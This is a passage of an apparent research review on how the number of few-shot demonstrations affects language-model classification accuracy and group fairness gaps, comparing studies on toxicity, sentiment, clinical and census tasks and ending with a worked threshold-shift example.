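Answers that the parser cannot read count as errors. With the original parser, F1 appeared to fall from 0.54 with one demonstration to 0.26 with five. With the corrected parser, F1 rose slightly over the same range, so the apparent drop was caused by the software and not by the added demonstrations.

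The cause of the failures is less clear. Dwivedi and Soni blame wordy answers and quote one, a 20-word sentence that ends with the label "World". But they capped answers at 20 tokens, and with its punctuation that sentence would have exceeded the cap before reaching the label. The original parser, as printed in the paper, also searches for a category name anywhere in the answer, ignoring case, so it would have found "World" in that sentence and a label in every other answer that the corrected parser reads as World, Sports or Business. The code that produced the 76% was probably stricter than the printed version, perhaps accepting only answers that contained the label alone.

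The authors take the corrected parser's low failure rate as confirmation that the remaining dip at two demonstrations is a real loss of accuracy. The loss may be real, but the parser records the first category name it finds, so it would misread an answer that mentions business before giving World as the category.

Failure rates also vary with the model and the test. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern-matching software failed to read only 0.1% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's answers on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, but 25.2% of its answers on GPQA, a much harder set.

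Errors in extracting answers from a model's output can also make demonstrations look more helpful than they are. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics problems, using demonstrations that included worked reasoning. The instructions told the model to put its answer in a marked box, but common evaluation software took the last number in the output as the answer. Models often didn't end their output in the form the software expected unless they had seen demonstrations. When Cheng and colleagues scored the number in the box instead, models of the Qwen2.5 series (2024) did about as well or better without demonstrations. Older models such as Llama 2 7B (2023) still did better with them.

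### Which explanations did Dwivedi and Soni test?

Their significance tests support the narrow conclusions that, with these prompts, Llama 3.1 8B did better with two demonstrations than with none, and Llama 3.3 70B did worse with two, five or eight. Their explanations are conjecture, as they did not look inside either model, which they propose as future work. They suggest that one or two demonstrations led the 70B model to reason about the examples, and that a longer series of short answers returns it to giving labels. For Scout, which activates only some of its parts for any given input, they suggest that different demonstrations activate different parts.

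They attribute Llama 3.1 8B's collapse at eight demonstrations to a prompt that exceeded its capacity. That is hard to believe, because the model accepts up to 128,000 tokens and eight AG News items are a few short paragraphs. Two other experiments described below gave the same model 15 or more demonstrations without a comparable collapse.

The paper also sorts the models by the strength of their "prior", meaning how well they can already do the task. It calls Scout's prior weak and GPT-4o-mini's strong, although Scout had the higher zero-shot score (0.877 against 0.845).

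Another possible cause, which the paper doesn't consider, is that one, two or three demonstrations cannot show all four categories. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) reports that small models almost never gave a label that was missing from their demonstrations. Llama 3.3 70B can't have followed this pattern as strictly, since a model restricted to two categories would have an F1 of at most about 0.4. A weaker bias towards the labels in its demonstrations could still explain part of its dip.

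### Ten draws and no parser

Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis (2026), in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*, avoided two of these problems. They repeated each few-shot setting with ten draws of demonstrations, and they chose the label to which the model gave the highest probability, so no answer could be unreadable. They tested five small open models from 2024 and 2025 with up to 15 demonstrations. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. These are the results on MNLI, a collection with three labels (the second sentence follows, contradicts the first, or neither):

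| Model | F1, zero-shot | Best F1 | Demonstrations at best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.395 | 0.454 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.634 | 0.686 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.687 | 0.718 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.799 | 0.809 | 15 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.508 | 0.806 | 15 |

Every model scored higher with examples, though picking the best of several settings overstates the benefit of the examples. Scores for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral and Gemma changed little as the number of examples varied. On two other datasets, Mistral's gains were below 0.004 and not statistically significant.

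Phi-4-mini, by contrast, collapsed on MNLI with one demonstration, giving almost every case the same label, and did not recover until it had more than five. At eight, its results still varied widely between draws, but by 15 it was nearly as accurate as Gemma, a model more than twice its size. Had the experiment stopped at five, demonstrations would have appeared only to harm this model's accuracy. The experiment used no parser, so parsing errors can't explain the collapse, which shows that a few demonstrations can substantially reduce accuracy. The collapse did not occur on QNLI, which has only two labels.

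### Over-prompting

Some researchers use the term "over-prompting" for a loss of accuracy caused by too many examples in the prompt. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with up to 160 examples in the prompt. In its main task, the models classified software requirements as functional (what the program must do) or non-functional (how well it must do it, such as how fast or securely).

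On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B performed best with about 5 to 20 examples and then declined gradually. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest of the seven, got worse from the start. All seven models date from 2023 to early 2025. In a version of the task with 12 categories, the smaller Llama and Gemma models fell steeply as examples were added, but the two GPT models did not drop much and DeepSeek-V3 improved between 120 and 160 examples.

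For these tests, Tang and colleagues chose the demonstrations that shared the most distinctive words with the sentence to be classified. Each added demonstration was therefore less similar to that sentence than the ones before it, so some of the decline may reflect weaker examples rather than the number of examples. Part of the decline also came from formatting, as Llama 3.2 3B tended to assign several categories to a single requirement. Prompts with one to five demonstrations mostly contain fewer than the number at which Tang and colleagues found that performance peaked, so over-prompting in their sense would not explain a drop between three and five.

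### From tens to thousands of examples

Prompts can now hold hundreds or thousands of examples, which is called many-shot prompting. The accuracy gains are often small for models without special training. In *MachineLearningLM* (2025), which tested models on classifying rows of tables, going from 8 to 512 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-5-mini (2025) by about 4.7% and that of o3-mini (2025) by about 1.8%. The accuracy of o3-mini fell between 64 and 512 examples. A model trained specifically to use long lists of examples gained more than 15%.

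The effect of adding examples depends heavily on the task. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-72B, a 2024 model, with 128 and 1,024 randomly chosen examples. With the larger number, accuracy fell from 61.6% to 55.1% on MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or neither. Accuracy rose from 38.2% to 52.7% on SMCalFlow, where the model translates requests into a specialised programming notation. The notation is unfamiliar, so the model can learn more of it from extra examples, whereas a capable model can already recognise a contradiction between two sentences.

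*MatheMagic* (2025) supports this reading. It asked models to work out altered rules of arithmetic from examples alone, which makes prior knowledge nearly useless. GPT-5 and GPT-5-nano (both 2025) improved steadily up to about 32 examples. The benefit of adding examples also depends on the number of labels. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting advertisements for illegal goods and services, accuracy levelled off at 16 to 32 examples with two labels but kept rising with more than two.

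### Do current frontier models still gain?

Adding examples sometimes raises accuracy, mainly when the model's difficulty is with the form of the answer. *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026) tested four frontier models on writing tool calls, the structured commands by which a model operates other software. On one benchmark, GPT-5.4, released in 2026, produced exactly the right call 5.7% of the time with no examples and 61.6% of the time with three. Its score without examples was low because the software couldn't read most of its output. The other three models gained 9 to 13 points on that benchmark. On the remaining datasets, three examples changed the scores by a few points at most.

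The same model went the other way on a legal classification task. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, asked whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With the benchmark's standard prompt, which has five or six demonstrations, GPT-5.4 answered yes to 98.7% of 154 clauses and was right 53.9% of the time. Without demonstrations it answered yes to 45.5% and was right 92.9% of the time. About half the clauses did contain the promise, so with demonstrations the model was doing little better than a coin toss. The zero-shot prompt kept the same task description and left out the examples, though this comparison covers only the one task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, also from 2026, got about 96% and 97% right with the very prompt on which GPT-5.4 failed. (Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, a company that sells a rule-based alternative to using language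 models alone, but this comparison is between language models.)

Both experiments show that demonstrations can still matter a great deal for a 2026 model. Neither varied the number of demonstrations between one and five, so they don't show how much the third or fifth one adds.

Examples also have less room to improve accuracy on many classification tasks. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models, without giving them any demonstrations, whether a person or an AI had written a text. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o (2024) scored 55%, barely above the 50% it would have scored by always giving the same answer. GPT-5.2 (2025) scored 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 94%. Demonstrations could raise that last score by at most six points, which would be hard to measure with 200 test cases.

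## Do other studies find wider or narrower group gaps when examples are added?

Other studies have found both wider and narrower gaps, and the same model's gap can widen on one dataset and narrow on another. In the broadest comparison, Aguirre and colleagues tested twelve models on three datasets with either no demonstrations or ten random ones. The gap in true positive rates widened in 23 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. Many of the models could barely do the task without demonstrations, so they started with almost no gap. Among the models that could already do it, the gap still widened more often than it narrowed, but the size of the change varied greatly. None of the studies below repeats Junias and colleagues' comparison of one, three and five demonstrations for depression detection.

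### Ten demonstrations on three text datasets

The twelve models date from 2022 and 2023. They include OpenAI's davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo, Google's UL2 and several versions of Meta's Llama. The three datasets differ in what the model has to decide and in how the groups are defined:

- Bias in Bios contains short biographies from the web. The model names the person's occupation from a list of eight, and the comparison is between women and men. The test set has 8,000 biographies, with 500 women and 500 men in each occupation.
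- Twitter Sentiment asks whether a tweet is happy or sad. It compares tweets in African-American English with tweets in Standard American English, as a stand-in for race. The test set has 8,000 tweets.
- HateXplain asks whether a social media post contains offensive language. The groups are the races of the people the post is about, not of its writer. Aguirre and colleagues give no size for this test set.

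The researchers measured performance by macro F1 and fairness by one minus the largest gap in true positive rate (TPR). They also started runs with five demonstrations, but stopped "after finding no meaningful differences in the results" and published no figures for them. That remark is the study's closest evidence on the effect of using one to five demonstrations.

According to the study's own summary, random demonstrations improved performance about 70% of the time and worsened fairness about 60% of the time. In the published scores, F1 rose in 23 of the 36 combinations (64%), and the TPR gap widened in the same number. The two changes tended to occur together. The gap widened in 18 of the 23 combinations where F1 rose, but in only 5 of the 13 where it did not.

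Much of this pattern comes from models that failed without demonstrations. On the tweets, LLaMA 65B had a zero-shot F1 of 0.004. Guessing would have scored about 0.50, so almost none of its answers can have contained a usable label. It missed nearly every tweet in both dialects, which gave it a nearly perfect fairness score of 0.998. With ten demonstrations, its F1 rose to 0.547 and its fairness score fell to 0.964, but the gap widened only because the model had started to give usable labels.

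Bias in Bios shows the same effect on a larger scale. Adding demonstrations increased the average TPR gap across all twelve models from 0.05 to 0.12. Nearly all of this increase came from the seven models with a zero-shot F1 below 0.30, whose average gap grew from 0.01 to 0.11. The other five models all had a zero-shot F1 of at least 0.65, and their average gap grew from 0.11 to 0.12.

The next table shows TPR gaps, converted back from fairness scores, for only the four models that Aguirre and colleagues name as the best performers across the three datasets.

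| Dataset | Model | F1, k = 0 | F1, k = 10 | TPR gap, k = 0 | TPR gap, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | davinci-003 | 0.641 | 0.700 | 0.153 | 0.260 |
| HateXplain | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.613 | 0.691 | 0.144 | 0.195 |
| HateXplain | Flan-UL2 | 0.609 | 0.684 | 0.290 | 0.162 |
| HateXplain | Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.634 | 0.599 | 0.065 | 0.289 |
| Bias in Bios | davinci-003 | 0.828 | 0.800 | 0.208 | 0.222 |
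| Bias in Bios | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.846 | 0.846 | 0.126 | 0.112 |
| Bias in Bios | Flan-UL2 | 0.867 | 0.842 | 0.072 | 0.154 |
| Bias in Bios | Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.650 | 0.847 | 0.016 | 0.068 |
| Twitter Sentiment | davinci-003 | 0.604 | 0.693 | 0.025 | 0.061 |
| Twitter Sentiment | GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.448 | 0.545 | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Twitter Sentiment | Flan-UL2 | 0.695 | 0.697 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Twitter Sentiment | Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.627 | 0.609 | 0.079 | 0.027 |

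The gap widened in eight of these twelve rows. Only davinci-003's gap moved in the same direction on all three datasets. Flan-UL2's gap nearly halved on HateXplain and doubled on Bias in Bios, while Llama 2 13B Chat went from having the smallest gap on HateXplain to having the largest. The link between better performance and a wider gap is less clear here than it was across all twelve models. The gap widened in five of the seven rows where F1 rose and in three of the five where it did not.

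Demonstrations widened the gaps of capable models most on HateXplain, where the average for these four rose from 0.16 to 0.23. The dataset is also hard for conventional classifiers. BERTweet, a small language model that Aguirre and colleagues fine-tuned on the task, had an F1 of 0.727 and a TPR gap of 0.60. When they trained it with a penalty for unequal true positive rates, the gap fell to 0.13 and F1 hardly changed. Most of the prompted models had gaps well below 0.60, but none matched BERTweet's F1.

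### Toxicity detection and a mislabelled comparison

*Inducing Group Fairness in LLM-Based Decisions* (Atwood, Lahoti and colleagues, 2024) seems to offer strong evidence that demonstrations widen group gaps in toxicity detection. The study tested Google's PaLM 2 S (2023) on 21,577 online comments and measured false positives, which are harmless comments labeled toxic. According to the paper's introduction, the false positive rate with zero-shot prompting was 89% higher for comments about Muslims than for comments about Christians, and 48% higher for comments about Jews. With few-shot prompting, the figures were 124% and 71%.

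The second pair of figures, 124% and 71%, belongs to a different classifier in the results tables. The tables list false positive rates as ratios to the rate for Christians, and the corresponding ratios, 2.24 and 1.71, appear under "fine-tuned". Atwood and colleagues built that classifier by training a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to predict toxicity from the numbers that PaLM 2 produces in its last layer for each comment. The dataset has 405,130 training comments. The paper describes only a zero-shot and a fine-tuned setting, and reports no result for prompts with demonstrations.

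The percentages therefore compare prompting with training, and they don't show the effect of adding demonstrations to a prompt. The abstract of a later version, *Inducing Group Fairness in Prompt-Based Language Model Decisions* (Atwood, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025), makes no claim about few-shot prompting.

### Stigmatizing language in health records

The clearest case of group gaps not changing comes from *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025), which tested whether models could detect prejudice in doctors' writing. It used 5,043 sentences from hospital discharge summaries, each containing a word such as "noncompliant" or "agitated". Annotators had marked whether each sentence cast the patient's behaviour in a negative light. Five open models, released between 2022 and 2024 and with up to 9 billion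 parameters, had to make the same judgement.

Chen and colleagues report using 0, 4, 8 and 16 examples per class. There are two classes, so the prompts held 0, 8, 16 or 32 examples, half of them stigmatizing. They drew the examples at random five times and tested the models on ten different splits of the data, each with 1,000 test sentences.

For sex, they measured the difference between women and men. For age and race, they measured how far each group was from the median group and reported the largest distance. The table gives averages over the five models. The F1 column is for the prompt that worked best, which listed typical features of stigmatizing language.

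| Demonstrations | F1, best prompt | TPR disparity by sex | by age | by race | FPR disparity by sex | by age | by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.838 | 0.005 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| 8 | 0.848 | 0.006 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.012 |
| 16 | 0.861 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.013 |
| 32 | 0.884 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.011 |

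F1 rose steadily as examples were added, while the disparities stayed the same. No average TPR disparity in the paper's tabulated results exceeds 0.013, although its discussion section gives the maximum as 0.016. Fine-tuned classifiers, trained on 3,543 sentences, were more accurate but had larger disparities, with mean TPR disparities of 0.037 by sex, 0.077 by age and 0.046 by race.

The disparities by race seem too small for groups of this size. Only 69 of the stigmatizing sentences in the whole dataset are about Asian patients, so a test set of 1,000 would contain about 14 of them. Missing one more of those 14 would lower the group's TPR by 0.07. Even if all 69 were in the test set, one sentence would change the TPR by 0.014, which is more than the average disparity by race in any row of the table. Averaging over ten splits removes some of the noise, but every split draws on the same 69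 sentences. The flat trend may well be real, but the exact figures are somewhat doubtful.

### Records turned into text

The remaining studies use tables of personal data. The experimenter turns each row into text, such as "age is 39, education is a bachelor's degree", and asks the model to predict an outcome. Unlike a comment's toxicity, this outcome often can't be known for certain from the text.

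*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad assessment of OpenAI's GPT models, found that GPT-3.5's demographic parity gap and equalized odds gap both narrowed as demonstrations were added, but its accuracy also fell. The test compared prompts with 0, 16 and 32 demonstrations on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The demonstrations were chosen to make high earners equally common in both groups, so the result may not carry over to demonstrations picked at random.

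Tenorio and colleagues used the same dataset in 2026 with much smaller models and found the opposite. They tested Google's Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B, as well as VaultGemma 1B, which Google trained with a technique that limits how much the model can memorise from any one text. All three were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. The test set had 1,000 people, 250 from each combination of race (Black or White) and income (above or below the threshold). Because the combinations are equal in size, accuracy equals balanced accuracy. The gap in the table is the larger of the TPR gap and the FPR gap.

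| Demonstrations | k | Gemma 3 1B, accuracy | Gap | Gemma 2 2B, accuracy | Gap | VaultGemma 1B, accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.538 | 0.05 |
| Random | 4 | 0.557 | 0.09 | 0.555 | 0.10 | 0.517 | 0.04 |
| Random | 8 | 0.517 | 0.03 | 0.574 | 0.12 | 0.491 | 0.04 |
| Balanced | 4 | 0.663 | 0.12 | 0.647 | 0.11 | 0.543 | 0.05 |
| Balanced | 8 | 0.601 | 0.09 | 0.577 | 0.03 | 0.589 | 0.05 |

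The two ordinary Gemma models started at exactly 0.50 with no gap. With four demonstrations, both scored above chance, but a racial gap of about 0.10 in true positive rate (TPR) appeared. In this test set, a gap of that size means the model correctly identified 25 more high earners in one group than in the other.

Going from four to eight demonstrations sometimes made the models less accurate. Gemma 3's accuracy fell back to 0.517 with random demonstrations, and its gap shrank to 0.03. Gemma 2's gap also shrank to 0.03 when its accuracy dropped from 0.647 to 0.577 with balanced demonstrations. Both models lost much of the accuracy they had gained from the first four demonstrations.

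VaultGemma's racial gap was 0.05 without demonstrations and 0.04 or 0.05 with them, even in the setting where its accuracy rose to 0.589. Tenorio and colleagues' statement that demonstrations consistently introduced racial bias across all models is therefore too strong for VaultGemma. They also tested two other datasets, one on reoffending (600 test cases) and one on credit risk (300). Accuracy stayed near chance on both, and on the reoffending data the models gave every case the same label, so neither dataset can show how demonstrations affect fairness.

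The third study, *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks* (Brown, Yan and colleagues, 2025), tested larger models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on hospital data. The models predicted whether patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center would go home within 24 hours, and whether emergency patients at a Boston hospital would move to intensive care within 24 hours. Each task used 1,500 patients. The prompts contained either no examples or the records of five similar patients with their outcomes. In a preliminary test, using more than five did not noticeably help.

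They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a random positive case than to a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.50. With the five demonstrations, GPT-3.5 fell from 0.537 to 0.512 on the discharge task, while GPT-4 rose from 0.629 to 0.638. On the intensive care task, GPT-3.5 rose from 0.517 to 0.608 and GPT-4 from 0.602 to 0.610. Gradient-boosted trees, a conventional method trained on each hospital's own records, scored 0.847 on the discharge task and 0.894 on the intensive care task.

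The study measured fairness in two ways, by the average of the TPR and FPR gaps and by the demographic parity gap, each between two groups by race, sex and age. On the discharge task, GPT-4 with demonstrations was the fairest of all the models on both measures, while demonstrations did not improve GPT-3.5's fairness. On the intensive care task, by contrast, GPT-4 was fairest without demonstrations, and GPT-3.5 became fairer with them for race and age.

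On intensive care, GPT-3.5 became both better at the task and fairer, which goes against the pattern in Tenorio and colleagues' data. The authors nonetheless warn that the language models seem to gain fairness by losing accuracy in every group, though they say this needs confirming. GPT-4 was significantly fairer than the conventional method in all 12 comparisons without demonstrations and in 10 with them.

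### The studies side by side

| Study | Models | Task (test cases) | Demonstrations | Performance | Group gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre and colleagues | 12 models, 2022–23 | Occupation (8,000), sentiment (8,000), offensive posts (not stated) | 0 or 10 | F1 rose in 23 of 36 combinations | TPR gap widened in 23, narrowed in 12 |
| Atwood and colleagues | PaLM 2 S, 2023 | Toxic comments (21,577) | 0 only, compared with fine-tuning | Better after fine-tuning | FPR ratio for Muslims 1.89 with prompting, 2.24 after fine-tuning |
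| Chen and colleagues | 5 open models, 2022–24 | Stigmatizing language (1,000 per split) | 0, 8, 16 or 32 | Mean F1 rose from 0.838 to 0.884 | Mean TPR disparity by race 0.010 at both ends |
| *DecodingTrust* | GPT-3.5 | Income | 0, 16 or 32, balanced | Accuracy fell | Both gaps narrowed |
| Tenorio and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B, 2024–25 | Income (1,000) | 0, 4 or 8, random or balanced | Accuracy rose from 0.50 to between 0.52 and 0.66 | Larger of TPR and FPR gaps rose from 0 to between 0.03 and 0.12 |
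| Brown, Yan and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Discharge (1,500), intensive care (1,500) | 0 or 5 | AUROC rose in 3 of 4 cases | Fairer for GPT-4 on discharge and GPT-3.5 on intensive care |

Only two of these studies use few-shot prompts with five or fewer demonstrations, and both compare them with prompts that have none. Any change could therefore come entirely from the first demonstration.

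### Why do the results differ?

Whether gaps widen or narrow depends partly on how well the model performed without demonstrations. A model that gives every case the same label has no gaps, so demonstrations that make it useful can only leave the gaps at zero or widen them. This explains the results for the two Gemma models on census data and most of the average change on Bias in Bios. It doesn't explain the result for davinci-003 on HateXplain, where F1 was reasonable without demonstrations and the TPR gap still grew from 0.15 to 0.26 with them.

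Whether a study finds a wider or narrower gap can also depend on whether it measures the gap as a ratio or a difference. For example, if demonstrations raise the false positive rate from 0.04 to 0.20 in one group and from 0.08 to 0.30 in another, the ratio between the groups falls from 2 to 1.5, but the difference grows from 0.04 to 0.10.

For more than two groups, the distance from the median that Chen and colleagues use is smaller than the full gap between the best-served and worst-served groups. With true positive rates of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.86 and 0.88, the largest distance from the median is 0.04 and the full gap is 0.08. The full gap can never be more than twice the largest distance, so an average disparity of 0.010 would correspond to an average full gap of at most 0.020, still far below the gaps in HateXplain.

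Aguirre and colleagues' scores for Bias in Bios probably exaggerate the contrast in the other direction. All 72 scores they publish for the dataset are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, as one would expect if each score described a single occupation, with its 500 women and 500 men, instead of all eight. If each score came from the occupation with the largest gap, the typical gap was smaller than the table above suggests.

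Tasks also differ in how easily the model can tell which group a case belongs to. Posts in HateXplain are about people of a particular race, and the words that make a post offensive often refer to that race. Chen and colleagues' best prompt contained a sentence from the patient's record and a keyword, but did not separately list the patient's sex, age or race. Unless the sentence mentioned them, the model had little basis for treating groups differently.

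Tenorio and colleagues tested the effect of deleting race from the census records. With four random demonstrations, the gap fell from 0.09 to 0.05 for Gemma 3 and from 0.10 to 0.03 for Gemma 2. With eight, it fell from 0.03 to 0.01 for Gemma 3 and from 0.12 to 0.08 for Gemma 2. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. The remaining gaps could come from other facts in the record that are related to race.

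Aguirre and colleagues added group labels to the prompts, with mixed results. When the zero-shot prompt named a tweet's dialect, UL2's TPR gap rose from 0.01 to 0.21, while Flan-UL2's hardly changed. On HateXplain, naming the race narrowed Flan-UL2's zero-shot gap from 0.29 to 0.18, but F1 fell from 0.61 to 0.50.

Instructions to be fair do not seem to explain much of the disagreement between studies. Tenorio and colleagues added a request to ignore race to the prompts with random demonstrations. For Gemma 3, the gap went from 0.09 to 0.11 with four demonstrations and stayed at 0.03 with eight. For Gemma 2, it narrowed by 0.02 in both cases, but accuracy dropped by more than two percentage points. Deleting race worked better than asking the model to ignore it. Atwood and colleagues found that adding sentences such as "Please be as fair as possible when making a decision" to zero-shot prompts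 had little or no effect on fairness. In the depression study, ethical framing did not stop false alarms from rising.

The demonstrations may also represent the groups unequally. *Fairness in Multi-modal Medical Diagnosis with Demonstration Selection* (2025) tested two models that read both medical images and text, with 8 to 16 demonstrations per case. Group gaps tended to be larger when the demographic make-up of the demonstrations was more uneven (correlation 0.67). Two studies with the same number of demonstrations can therefore get different results depending on how the demonstrations were chosen.

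### Results on newer models

None of the six studies in the table tests a model released in 2026. Tenorio and colleagues published in May 2026, but their models date from 2024 and 2025 and have at most about 2 billion parameters. Li and colleagues published in April 2026 and chose GPT-4o-mini as their main model for six fairness tasks, partly because it was cheap enough for repeated runs. Junias and colleagues used the same 2024 model.

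Current models are less likely to fail completely without demonstrations, so the capable models in the older studies are a better guide to how they will behave. Among those capable models, gaps widened in some cases and narrowed in others. High accuracy also limits how large a gap can be. If two groups have the same number of real positives and the overall TPR is t, where t is at least one half, the largest possible gap is 2 × (1 − t), which occurs when all the missed positives are in one group. With or without demonstrations, the gap can therefore be at most 0.06 at a TPR of 0.97 and at most 0.50 at a TPR of 0.75.

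The limit is much looser for a small group, because its members contribute little to the overall rate. If one in ten real positives belongs to the group, a classifier with an overall TPR of 0.97 could still miss 30% of the group's positives. A newer model also may not be highly accurate on tasks such as predicting income or a patient's discharge, where the record may not contain enough information to determine the answer.

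## Why would added examples change errors in one group more than in another?

Demonstrations can make a model more likely to give one label to everyone, and that alone can change error rates by different amounts in different groups. If more people in one group have scores close to the cutoff between labels, the same shift changes more of their labels. Demonstrations can also show a link between a group and an outcome, such as when every qualified applicant in the prompt is a man. Researchers have produced both effects in experiments, but nobody has shown which one causes the changes between one, three and five demonstrations.

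### What demonstrations convey

The three-shot prompt for the bookkeeping job shows the model at least four things: the format of an answer (one word after "Qualified:"), the set of labels ("yes" and "no"), how common each label is (one "yes", two "no"), and which kinds of applicant get which label. The format and the set of labels are the same for every applicant, so they affect gaps between groups mainly by preventing parse failures, which may be more common in one group. How common each label is and which kinds of applicant get it can change the decisions themselves.

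In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative and asked it to label others. The model tended to predict whichever label was more common in the prompt, which they called majority label bias. It also favoured labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias). After three positive reviews and then one negative, it labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive. Reordering the same four reviews could change accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%.

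Majority label bias also helps explain why a single demonstration can lower accuracy. On a dataset with 14 topics, mean accuracy fell from 36.0% with no demonstrations to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated the only label in the prompt. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found that the order of demonstrations affected accuracy in models of every size they tested, and that a good order for one model was not necessarily good for another.

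Newer models still show these biases, though often more weakly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested open models and GPT-5 nano with eight or more examples. Reordering the examples changed accuracy by about 2.0 percentage points (one standard deviation), almost as much as using different ones (2.3 points). *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?* (2023) reports that resistance to majority label bias varies widely between models and tasks. In the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), larger models and those trained to follow instructions were less affected in a four-shot test.

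A model also prefers some answers before it is given any demonstrations, and adding demonstrations can reverse those preferences. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) describes a 30-billion-parameter Llama model that avoided option C with no demonstrations and favoured it with five.

Changing the number of demonstrations usually also changes the label balance. If the demonstrations are drawn at random from a large pool split evenly between two labels, the chance that they all have the same label is 100% with one demonstration, 25% with three and about 6% with five.

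### Do models learn which cases get which label?

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model handles a prompt like a document with a hidden pattern, or concept, such as a list of names and nationalities. Its prediction is then an average over the possible concepts, weighted by how well each one fits the prompt:

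P(label | prompt) = Σ P(label | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

The sum runs over all concepts, and each added demonstration moves weight toward the concepts that fit it. Xie and colleagues proved that, if the right concept is distinct enough from the others, the predictions approach the best possible as the number of demonstrations grows. They also trained small models on artificial text, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. But the order of the demonstrations also affected accuracy, and some prompts without demonstrations did better than prompts with them.

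*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) concludes that demonstrations help mainly by showing the format, the possible labels and the kind of text to expect. The researchers gave six models, including GPT-3, 16 demonstrations each. Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered performance by only 0 to 5 percentage points, which casts doubt on the idea that models learn much from the labels. Replacing the texts with unrelated sentences usually lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points.

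Later work revised that conclusion. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the probabilities that models gave to the correct labels, which can change even when accuracy does not. Wherever a model did better than guessing, random labels almost always made its predictions worse. Llama 2 70B, the most capable model they tested, got worse on all nine tasks. Models could also learn to identify which of two of the paper's authors had written a private message, a task that could not have been in their training data.

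Kossen and colleagues suggest that Min and colleagues saw little effect from random labels partly because they used only 16 demonstrations and mostly smaller models. The harm from random labels grew as the prompt got longer, so a prompt with one to five demonstrations may teach a model more about how common each label is than about which cases should get it. Models also gave more weight to later demonstrations and struggled to learn labels that contradicted patterns from training.

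### The same shift for everyone

Zhao and colleagues found that the biases together usually produce "a simple shift in the model's output distribution". With one prompt, GPT-3 classified too many reviews as positive, but raising the threshold for a positive label from a probability of 0.50 to 0.68 brought accuracy to 94%. The model's probabilities already separated positive reviews from negative ones well, but the original threshold was too low.

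To see how such a shift affects two groups, suppose a classifier gives each person a score and labels everyone above 0 positive. Within each group, the scores of real positives and of real negatives follow normal distributions (bell curves) with a standard deviation of 1. Real negatives average −1.0 in group A and −0.5 in group B, while real positives average 1.0 in group A and 1.5 in group B. The averages are 2 apart in both groups, so the classifier separates positives from negatives equally well in each, but both of group B's averages are half a point higher.

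Demonstrations then add the same constant to everyone's score. The share of people above the threshold is

share labelled positive = Φ(average score + shift)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Applied to real negatives this gives the FPR, and applied to real positives it gives the TPR.

With no shift, the FPR is Φ(−1.0) = 0.16 in group A and Φ(−0.5) = 0.31 in group B, a gap of 0.15. The TPRs are Φ(1.0) = 0.84 and Φ(1.5) = 0.93, a gap of 0.09. A shift of +0.5 raises the FPRs to Φ(−0.5) = 0.31 in group A and Φ(0) = 0.50 in group B, and the TPRs to Φ(1.5) = 0.93 and Φ(2.0) = 0.98. The gaps in the table come from unrounded rates.

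| Shift | FPR, A | FPR, B | FPR gap | TPR, A | TPR, B | TPR gap | Balanced accuracy, A | Balanced accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
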